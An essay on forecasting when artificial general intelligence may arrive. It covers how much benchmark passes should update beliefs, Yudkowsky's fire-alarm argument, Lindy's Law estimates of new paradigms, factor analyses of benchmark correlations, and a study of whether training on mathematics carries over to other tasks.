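Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, used an old puzzle to show how two methods can give the same answer. The puzzle is to take a chessboard with two opposite corners removed and cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Or somebody could notice that each domino has to cover one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

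The colouring argument applies directly to bigger boards, and mathematicians use it for many other tiling problems. The brute-force search has to start again for each board. But if all you see is the answer "impossible", you can't tell which method produced it.

Roitblat thinks all AI tests have the same logical problem, called affirming the consequent. People reason that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, so a system that passes must have general intelligence. This doesn't follow, because a system without general intelligence might also pass. Roitblat compares it to trying to tell who took a cookie from the fact that it is missing.

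Roitblat's example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed so that developers couldn't easily buy success. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Roitblat imagined a developer who generates every suitable grid, pays people to label the rule behind each one, and trains a model on the labels. The model would pass the test, but the people would have done all the reasoning.

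This shows that a pass doesn't prove a system has a general method, but forecasters don't need proof. If one of your children loves cookies and the other hates them, you should question the one who loves them first when a cookie goes missing. In the same way, a pass can be evidence of a general method.

The strength of that evidence depends on how probable the narrow routes are, and Roitblat shows only that they are possible. There are 10<sup>900</sup> ways to colour a 30 by 30 grid in ten colours. The rules of the test would exclude nearly all of them, but it's hard to believe that anyone could label the rest by hand. It is much more realistic that a program could generate similar puzzles for a model to practise on. A pass is much weaker evidence if the model has had a lot of this practice, and slightly weaker even if it has had none.

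### The missing update

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen described what he called a missing update. When a language model does something impressive, people conclude, rightly in his view, that AI is more generally intelligent than they had thought. He believes they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought, but that they tend not to.

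If you see a small child carrying a suitcase you thought was full of books, you should find it more likely both that the child is very strong and that the suitcase is nearly empty.

Numbers make the two updates easier to see. Say you give an AI system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and you are 80% sure that a certain test requires general intelligence. To keep things simple, a general system always passes, and a narrow one passes only if the test doesn't require general intelligence. Out of 100 such cases:

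| | Test requires general intelligence | Test doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| System is general | 8 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| System is narrow | 72 (fails) | 18 (passes) |

The system passes in 28 cases and is general in 10 of those, so your credence that it is general rises from 10% to 36%. People miss a second update. The test required general intelligence in only 8 of the 28 cases, so your credence that it requires general intelligence should fall from 80% to 29%.

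Next you look at what else the system can do. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, you can be fairly sure that they can also use its ideas somewhere new. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "broken inference" when people apply it to language models. Demski, who was far more optimistic about AI, had noticed the same thing. He found a model excellent as an interactive textbook on category theory, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply an idea in a slightly new way. (He hadn't yet tried this with the newer models that reason step by step.)

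If you conclude from failures like these that the system is narrow, your estimate drops from 36% to 0%, below the 10% you started with. You have learned from the pass only that the test was easier than it looked.

Benson-Tilsen argued that the inference fails because of how these systems are trained. Developers train them to do short, easily scored tasks with many examples, but much of what would show real understanding takes a long time, is hard to score and leaves few written examples.

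The missing update also answers the formula for necessary steps, by which any step that has to happen, and wasn't certain to, must raise the forecast. Suppose that AI can't reach the full capability by 2040 unless it passes some test by 2030, and a forecaster imagines 100 futures:

| What happens by 2030 | Futures | Full capability by 2040 | Credence after learning this |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes by a general method | 20 | 14 | 70% |
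| AI passes by a narrow method | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| AI doesn't pass | 50 | 0 | 0% |

A forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the full capability will arrive. If she hears only that AI has passed, 50 futures remain possible, and the full capability arrives in 20 of them, so she moves to 40%, as the formula requires. If she then hears that the method was narrow, she returns to 20%. The formula gave the right update for a pass alone, but she has now observed a pass by a narrow method, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.

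The ratio can also be below 1. She might think that a general method would probably have passed the test first if the full capability were close, and so put 17 in the first row instead of 14, and 3 in the second instead of 6. The ratio would then be about 0.44, and a narrow pass would rightly lower her probability of AGI from 20% to 10%, even though AI had to pass the test to reach AGI.

### Moving the goalposts

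People who make the missing update often say that a test they once took seriously no longer counts, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, defended them on the grounds that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. Engineers had to get cars to stay in their lane before they could find out that pranksters would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, or that one would drive into wet concrete. The post also said that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have thought a top score in an advanced school biology exam took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 got one, apparently with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts.

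Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made a similar defence in a December 2025 essay. He wrote that if someone had shown him the latest models in 2020, he would have been certain they could automate half of all knowledge work. They plainly hadn't, so he concluded that such work involved more than he had realised. He thought the models lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning on the job.

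It's reasonable to change your mind about what a test measures. But *The AI Progress Paradox* also claimed that the finish line recedes almost as fast as AI approaches it, and that forecasts based on current abilities are always likely to be too optimistic. Anyone who expects this should already allow for it in their forecast. An engineer who has run into five hidden problems should expect a sixth and add time for it now. If it doesn't turn up, her forecast should move earlier. By conservation of expected evidence, she can't expect each success to move her forecast later. Patel seems to have allowed for this, since he expected that in 2030 AI would be far more useful and he would be naming further things it lacked.

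Goals also don't keep receding forever. In 2023 the post could still say that self-driving cars weren't ready for general use, but Waymo, one of the companies it discussed, now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

### Demski's objections

Demski made his charge of god-of-the-gaps reasoning while arguing about one experiment. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had trained language models on examples of an unnamed function's inputs and outputs, and the models could sometimes write the function's code, which they had never seen. Demski took this as a sign of a little creativity. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a name to ideas they already had. A child works out what a chair is before learning the word "chair", and Benson-Tilsen considers the first step the important one.

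The charge seems unfair in this case. Benson-Tilsen had already written in 2023 that language models can combine concepts but don't rework them to fit new situations as people do, so he didn't invent the distinction to dismiss this result.

The charge has more force on the question of testing. Demski asked whether a benchmark, perhaps one made of analogies, could show the missing ability. Benson-Tilsen doubted that it would help much, because benchmark tasks have to be short, easy to score and fairly similar to one another, and he thought AI could do well on such tasks without understanding much. He may be right, but if an ability is hard to test for, it is also hard to tell whether AI still lacks it.

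Benson-Tilsen did offer predictions, including that AI probably wouldn't, in the next few years, match current language models using 300 times less training data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000.) But he found such questions frustrating, because somebody might train a small model on the internal workings of a large one and claim to have met the target. By that standard, copying the large model outright would count as using no data at all. He would say that this missed the point, and they would accuse him of moving the goalposts.

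One solution is for the test to specify the method as well as the score. A commenter asked Benson-Tilsen about an AI that solved more than 95% of Olympiad problems without ever having seen a human proof, problem or mathematical library. He said that this "would be really crazy to see", and that it would probably mean the AI could come up with interesting mathematical concepts. A similar score from an AI trained on human mathematics hardly interests him. He said this before the 2025 gold-medal results, so he can't have changed his standards to dismiss them.

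Demski agreed that language models called for some sort of missing update. He had expected a computer that could converse this well to understand much more than these models do. But he thought conversation and understanding might still go together, and that people might have been wrong only to expect them at the same moment. In that case, later models should gradually fill the gaps. If Benson-Tilsen is right, test scores could keep rising while the important gaps remain.

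They also disagreed about how far to extend the trend. Demski said he felt as if they were watching water rise behind a dam while Benson-Tilsen insisted that the top was still a long way up. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water was rising because somebody had opened another dam upstream, which was now fully open. By the upstream dam he meant the huge stock of human writing that models had learned from. People can check this alternative explanation for the progress, because it predicts a slowdown once the writing runs out, unless developers find another source of progress.

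Demski thought AI developers would overcome the remaining barriers. They had overcome earlier ones twice, by training models on human ratings of their answers in 2022 and on problems with checkable solutions in 2024. He added that the next breakthrough might lead to another, because an AI that only combined existing human ideas could still speed up AI research a great deal.

By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his probability of an AI takeoff before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%, after going through what would have to happen in the next few years and considering how plausible each step was. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how anyone got as high as 30%. He thought there was less than a 4% chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030.

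### When nobody knows the method

People can justify leaving a forecast unchanged after an AI succeeds at a task only if they know how it succeeded, as they did with Deep Blue. With newer systems, outsiders often have to guess.

Suppose the forecaster with the 100 futures hears that AI has passed, and is 90% sure that the method was narrow. Her credence should be:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25%

So a sceptic who doesn't know the method, as outsiders mostly didn't after the 2025 Olympiad, owes the result at least a small update.

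The claim that each success comes from a technique that works on only one task has also become harder to defend. That was true of Deep Blue, but much the same training now produces models that write letters, translate, program and pass biology exams. A sceptic can still argue that these tasks all have plenty of examples or clear right answers, and that AI trained this way will do badly on tasks that have neither. This argument gives a reason to expect particular failures, so studies of how AI handles unfamiliar tasks could prove it wrong.

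## The view that the capability may come without warning

People who think AI's successes are weak evidence about AGI often add that AGI must be a long way off. Others agree that the evidence is weak but don't think AGI must be far away. They think it could arrive in three years or in thirty, and that the news about AI might look much the same either way until it does.

### Smoke and fire alarms

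In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), used this experiment to explain what fire alarms are for. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish about leaving.

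Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. He thought people would be able to argue about the meaning of anything AI did short of AGI, so they would never all agree that AGI was ten years away, or even two.

Yudkowsky expects evidence before the capability arrives, but he doesn't expect it to produce agreement. He took AlphaGo as a sign that existing techniques were more general than he had thought, whereas after Deep Blue he had decided that chess was easy. He explained that people often reach the second kind of conclusion because they misjudge how hard various tasks are for a machine, and the impressive tasks that AI masters first will tend to be the ones they misjudged most.

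Yudkowsky's main evidence that people don't see big inventions coming is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. (Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he lost the source.) He thinks people say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and that this feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before.

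Two striking stories can't show how often experts are surprised, and there were already signs in 1939 that atomic bombs might be possible. Leo Szilard, another physicist, had applied for a patent on the chain reaction five years earlier, and that summer he helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt about the bombs. Fermi changed his mind well before his reactor ran. Most other people learned about atomic bombs from the news about Hiroshima. The cases better support a narrower claim Yudkowsky also makes, that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, which outsiders can't see. One commenter granted that a secret AGI might already exist but found this argument not "probabilistic enough", since seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

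Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can see far ahead. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said a robot couldn't empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said AI wouldn't get 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where you need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50 or 60%, and within months researchers reported about 70%.

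He concluded that people who struggle to predict two years of AI research can't be confident about ten. That doesn't always follow. Even without knowing what a six-year-old will learn in the next two years, you can be sure she won't be a surgeon in ten, because you know how long it takes to train one. But nobody knows how long it takes to invent AGI.

A survey of 352 AI researchers gave him further reason for doubt. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task and said 44 years. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for several particular jobs, ending with one they expected to be automated especially late, which may have made their answers later. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years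 depending on the questions can't be based on much knowledge of the date.

### A constant chance every year

Another commenter compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. On average this takes 20 rolls. Just before the roll that comes up 1, you will still expect to need 20 more. You can know in advance that you will be wrong by that much, but you can't avoid it.

Suppose AGI works like this, with one roll a year. Each year it has a 5% chance of arriving, whatever AI did the year before. The chance that it arrives within ten years is:

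1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40%

If a year passes without AGI, nine rolls are left before the same date, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 37%. If AGI arrives, the chance jumps to 100%. By conservation of expected evidence, the weighted average should still be 40%:

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37% = 40%

So the jump is perfectly consistent.

| Years passed without AGI | Chance by the original date | Chance within the next ten years |
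|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 37% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 40% |
| 9 | 5% | 40% |

Someone who forecasts whether AGI will arrive by a fixed date gets less confident with each year that passes without it. If AGI then arrives in the tenth year, her forecast just beforehand will have been 5%, and she will look foolish although she did everything right. Someone who asks every year about the next ten years will answer 40% every time. This doesn't break the rule either, because the question changes from "by 2036" to "by 2037", and the extra year makes up for the one that has passed.

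A forecaster who thinks the capability may come without warning can watch AI pass any number of tests without changing her ten-year forecast. The argument that some partial success must count as evidence doesn't apply to her, because she rejects its first premise, that AI will visibly do some lesser thing before it reaches the full capability. Yudkowsky suspected that the best forecasters of flight and nuclear power were those who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when the technology was decades away and when it was a day away.

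Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has remarked that someone who expects AGI to come very fast from a single large advance may never be more than 25% confident that it's less than two years away until it's basically too late. For the forecaster with the die, the chance of AGI within two years is always about 10%.

She knows that her die has 20 sides, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AGI. So after a long run of rolls without a 1, you should start to suspect that the die has more sides than you thought.

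### Byrnes's next paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has described how AGI might arrive suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that language models would never do things like start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expects a different kind of AI to do this, one that learns more like a brain.

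Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, as in the title of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), but in June 2026 he added a note that he regretted the word "plateau". Language models might keep improving at many things while staying bad at a few that matter, just as chess programs get better every couple of years and nobody expects one to take over the world. If so, both rapid progress and a slowdown in language models are weak evidence about when AGI will come.

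Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a better approach exists. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design, and the instructions for building it fit in our genes. So he thinks there must be a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has found yet.

He expects it to arrive suddenly because of how it would differ from language models. They became useful quickly by imitating what people write, but he thinks it's unclear how they could get far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. For a long time, language models would outperform it at everything it could do, and few people would pay attention to it. By the time it was doing impressive work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

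Byrnes guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would take up to 30 person-years of research and two years or less of calendar time. He doesn't rule out a single training run that covers the important part of that gap within a week. He also thinks the training could run on something like one gaming graphics card, so there might be no giant data centre to reveal the project.

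Byrnes expects this to happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he stresses that nobody knows. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of it happening in that range would be at most 54%. So if "probably" means much more than an even chance, he must be using some evidence about the date. He doubts that it will take less than five years because of where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving. Even Byrnes thinks that some progress is informative, though he is watching a part of the field that most forecasters ignore.

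### What follows if progress is uninformative

An AI success with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally likely whether or not AGI is coming soon, so it is no reason to lower your credence that AGI is coming soon. Showing that a test score isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive removes a reason to expect it soon, but doesn't give a reason to expect it late.

If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the possible dates are spread widely. It is about as likely to arrive next year as to take more than 58 years.

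In late 2025, Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Spread evenly over seven years, that is less than 1 in 7,000 a year. If the yearly chance stayed that low, it would take nearly 5,000 years for the chance that AGI had arrived to reach 50%. Bouchard could say that the yearly chance will rise later, but would need to know a good deal about what AI lacks and how long it will take to find. Bouchard does have arguments of that kind, such as how slowly AI learns, and the estimate has to rest on them because dismissing test scores can't justify it.

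Yudkowsky made the same demand of people who say AGI is decades away. They would have to know which advances are missing and how hard each one is to make, and he doubts anyone will know that until AGI is nearly built. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that people who shared his doubts about language models could feel fairly safe about that year and probably the next, but should be less and less certain after that, since ten or twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent a technique, refine it and scale it up. It took only five years to get from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4.

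Forecasters who don't know when the capability will arrive can't be confident that it will come early, either. Carlini (2025) writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he wouldn't be surprised if language models could do most economically useful intellectual work better than human experts within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

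### Estimating from ignorance

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how soon you should expect a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach to AI, if all you know is how long ago the last one came. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answered people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander used Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has gone on for a while will typically go on for about as long again. He explained it with two geysers. If you read on a sign that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, there's a good chance that it will erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it almost certainly won't.

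Call the time since the last eruption *a*, and suppose you turned up at a random moment between two eruptions. The chance that nothing happens for a further time *t* is:

a / (a + t)

Nothing happens in that time only if the whole gap is longer than *a* + *t*, which means you turned up in the first *a* / (*a* + *t*) of it. The chance of doing that at random is also *a* / (*a* + *t*). The first geyser therefore has a 10/70, or 14%, chance of staying quiet for the next hour and an 86% chance of erupting.

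The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so in 2026 *a* is 9. The chance of no equally large advance within three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of one is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to 2010, and the same calculation gives about a 25% chance of an advance that large within five years. He points out that people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it in about the same time.

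This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "it needs a new paradigm" settles the matter, but the numbers themselves are shaky. They depend on which past advance you count from, and Alexander's own list of landmarks offers several:

| Last advance of the kind AGI needs | Years before 2026 | 25% chance of the next one within |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reason step by step (2024) | 2 | 8 months |
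| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years |

Alexander chose the middle two because well-known critics of language models, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, still expect AGI to use deep learning or ideas from it. That reason is sensible, but it depends on knowledge of AI, and the rule is for people who have none.

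The assumption about turning up at a random moment is also a problem. A month after the transformer appeared, the formula would have given even odds of another advance as large within the next month, which nobody who knew the history of AI should have believed. Alexander assumed the same distribution in the earlier essay and admitted that he didn't know what this meant for AI.

An advance as important as the transformer also might not be the one that leads to AGI. If one in three such advances would, the 25% chance of one within three years becomes about an 8% chance of one that leads to AGI. Developers would then need time to build on it, although Alexander expects this to go quickly because AI companies already have the computing power. He also thinks that if the easiest discoveries have already been made, the growing number of researchers would more than make up for it.

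The rule doesn't always favour people who expect AGI soon. Alexander applied it to the current run of AI progress, which he dated from 2019, and got a 22% chance that the run would end within two years.

In his debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set out to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years, and much of his case consists of attacks on the reasons people give for expecting it soon. In effect, he treats a long wait as the default. Ignorance can justify expecting a long wait if you count from far enough back, but it can't justify being sure of one. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, sets *a* to 70 in Alexander's formula. That gives an even chance that AGI takes another 70 years or more, but also a one in eight chance that it comes within ten.

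Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people working on the dangers of AI put too much effort into plans for the next ten years. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls for work that would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years. A commenter on the essay *Broad Timelines* disagreed. He accepted what seemed to be its main point but thought that most people should still focus on early dates, which he considered more dangerous and easier to plan for. Someone who thinks a wide range of dates is possible could make either choice.

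### Whether weaker versions would come first

Important technologies usually appear in a bad version first, which counts against this view. Byrnes concedes that when there is a lot of money to be made, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat are weak support for his case, because hardly anyone was looking for those ideas, while thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better comparison, because mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1859 and there is a million-dollar prize for a proof, yet the proof might still turn out to be short.

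A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that before anyone has a complete brain-like AI, someone will have a weaker one and will probably combine it with language models. He thought a clumsier version would work on a huge cluster of computers long before such a system could learn on a gaming card. He expected that version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on the card. He added that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years to develop.

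Byrnes and the commenter interpret AlphaZero differently. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games. Byrnes says that it took a lot of work to get such a system to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get far beyond it. The commenter estimated that the second step takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and noted that computers took many years to pass through the human range at both chess and Go.

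The commenter is probably right that weaker versions would come first. But if they appeared only a year or two before the full capability, or only inside one company, most forecasts would barely move until then. An outsider would also have to work out which weak systems would lead to the full capability and which would not.

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two views. Suppose she gives language models a 20% chance of becoming AGI by 2040 and, independently, gives some new approach a 15% chance. Her total is:

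1 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 32%

If progress in language models then leads her to raise the 20% to 40%, her total rises to 49%. If they stall completely and she lowers the 20% to zero, her total is still 15%, because their failure doesn't change her estimate for the other approach.

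## Whether success on one task carries over to others

Suppose a forecaster gives language models a 20% chance of becoming AGI by 2040, and a model then gets a record score in mathematics. How much she should raise her estimate depends largely on whether success in mathematics carries over to other tasks.

Researchers can look for transfer by comparing many models' scores on many tests, by training a model on one subject and testing it on others, or by studying what happens when people give AI real work. So far, the evidence for transfer between written tests is better than the evidence for transfer from tests to work.

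### One factor behind many scores

Epoch AI collects AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing them. For each pair of benchmarks, it checked how similarly the two ranked the models that had taken both. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

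In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people, with those who did well on one mental test tending to do well on others. He suggested that a single general ability influenced all the scores. Psychologists developed factor analysis to look for hidden causes like this, and AI researchers now use it on language models.

Suppose one hidden quantity affects every benchmark, and everything else that affects a benchmark is peculiar to that benchmark. Call the correlation between a benchmark and the hidden quantity its loading. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8:

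0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Researchers can measure correlations like 0.72 but not the loadings, so they estimate the loadings by finding the ones that best reproduce the correlations. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of the variance in models' scores on that benchmark that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for a loading of 0.9 and 64% for a loading of 0.8. Papers usually report the average of these shares over all the benchmarks.

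Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in models' scores across tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) looked at 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and the basic prediction of text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A single factor fitted the data badly, though, and the analysis needed a second, weaker factor.

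*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied a related method to a more varied set of benchmarks, where the largest component accounted for about half of the variance. That component gave positive weight to graduate-level science questions, contest mathematics, programming and video games. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than it is.

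Epoch AI also combines the scores into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability *c* and a benchmark has difficulty *d*, the expected score is roughly:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(c − d)</sup>)

Here *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare an old model with a new one tested on much harder benchmarks, as long as other models have been tested on some benchmarks from both sets.

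The method assumes that one scale is enough, so a rising index isn't evidence that models have a single general ability. The index does predict the separate benchmark scores well, which is better evidence. Its median correlation with the benchmarks is 0.90, although those same scores were used to calculate it, and for one benchmark the correlation is only 0.46.

### Why the scores rise together

If every child in a school were tested on reading and on throwing a ball, the two scores would correlate because older children are better at both. Factor analysis would find a general factor, even though practicing throwing doesn't teach anyone to read.

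Age alone can produce a high correlation between two skills. If reading and throwing each have a correlation of 0.85 with age, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. That is almost the same as the median correlation Epoch AI found between AI benchmarks.

For AI models, the equivalent of age is their release date and the amount of computing power and data used to train them. Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), studied about 100 public models and found that a few factors accounted for most of the differences in their scores. Within each model family, those factors rose predictably with the computing power used in training.

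Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing models of the same size released in the same month would be more informative, but there are rarely enough of them.

The tests may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong general factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If ten tests all consist of short questions with definite answers, their common factor might be skill at answering that kind of question.

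*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because their customers want models that can do everything. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after learning only to predict text from the web.

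Beyond the general component, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker one that gave high scores to models that were good at operating computers but bad at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks where the model acts on its own, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The author took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, but the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

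AI could still become good at nearly everything in a contingent world, because developers could keep paying for one skill after another. But each new skill would do little to improve the others, so progress would depend on continued funding. A forecaster who believes in that world should therefore watch investment more closely than any particular score.

Correlations across models are still useful for some predictions. A child who can throw a ball 30 metres is more likely to be able to read, because he is probably older. The inference fails if somebody has coached him in throwing. Similarly, a high mathematics score is good evidence that a model will do well on other tests if its developer trained it much as other developers train theirs, but weaker evidence if the developer trained it specially for mathematics. Researchers can only learn the effect of special training by trying it.

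### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Some were better at other tasks than the models they were built from, and some were worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently did better outside mathematics than those trained to copy worked solutions. But the models differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment.

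They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy tried the problems itself and got a reward whenever its final answer was right. Another learned to imitate solutions that a larger model had written, after the researchers had thrown out those with wrong answers. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After copying solutions |
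|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies are almost equally good at contest mathematics, and you couldn't tell from those scores alone that one had become better at programming and the other worse. This supports the critics' point that the same score can mean different things depending on the method behind it. But the first copy trained only on mathematics and its programming score still rose by 11 points, which contradicts the claim that each success comes from a technique that works on only one task.

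Reinforcement learning seems to have done less damage because it changed the model less. The researchers asked both copies to write a resignation email to a boss. In the email from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, only 14 words or parts of words ranked differently than they would have in the original model. In the other copy's email, 158 did, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong in long attempts at math problems.

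Part of the apparent transfer is the model retaining skills it already had. The score for following instructions rose by less than one point after reinforcement learning, which suggests that training on mathematics didn't harm this skill, but not that it improves it.

Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplying by 100. On four tests that need little reasoning, including the last two in the table, this index was +29 after reinforcement learning and −41 after copying. Most of the +29 comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Relative gains are larger when the starting score is low, and without CoQA the index is only about +5.

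The very large gain in planning may also have come mainly from the model learning to reason at length before answering, or to give its answers in the form the test expected. Both methods produced the gain, and the original model had done very badly at planning for one that could already answer 43% of hard science questions. Both skills are useful, but a model needs to learn them only once, so further training on mathematics might not bring another gain as large.

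How well a skill carries over may also depend on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that training on other subjects improved models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, all of which were common in their original training text. Less familiar tasks, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, needed training of their own.

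The experiment by Huan and colleagues is the best kind of evidence about causation, but it covers one fairly small model and about 47,000 mathematics problems. A much larger model might transfer more of what it learns to other tasks, or it might have less left to gain. The tests were all short written tasks that a computer could mark, so they can't show whether training on mathematics helps with a month-long project.

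### A test that stopped measuring skill

Critics often explain a high score by saying that the model had seen the answers or that the test was bad. Both were true of SWE-bench Verified, for a while the standard test of AI programming.

The test has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code to fix the bug, and hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experienced programmers had checked the problems. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to limits in the models or flaws in the test.

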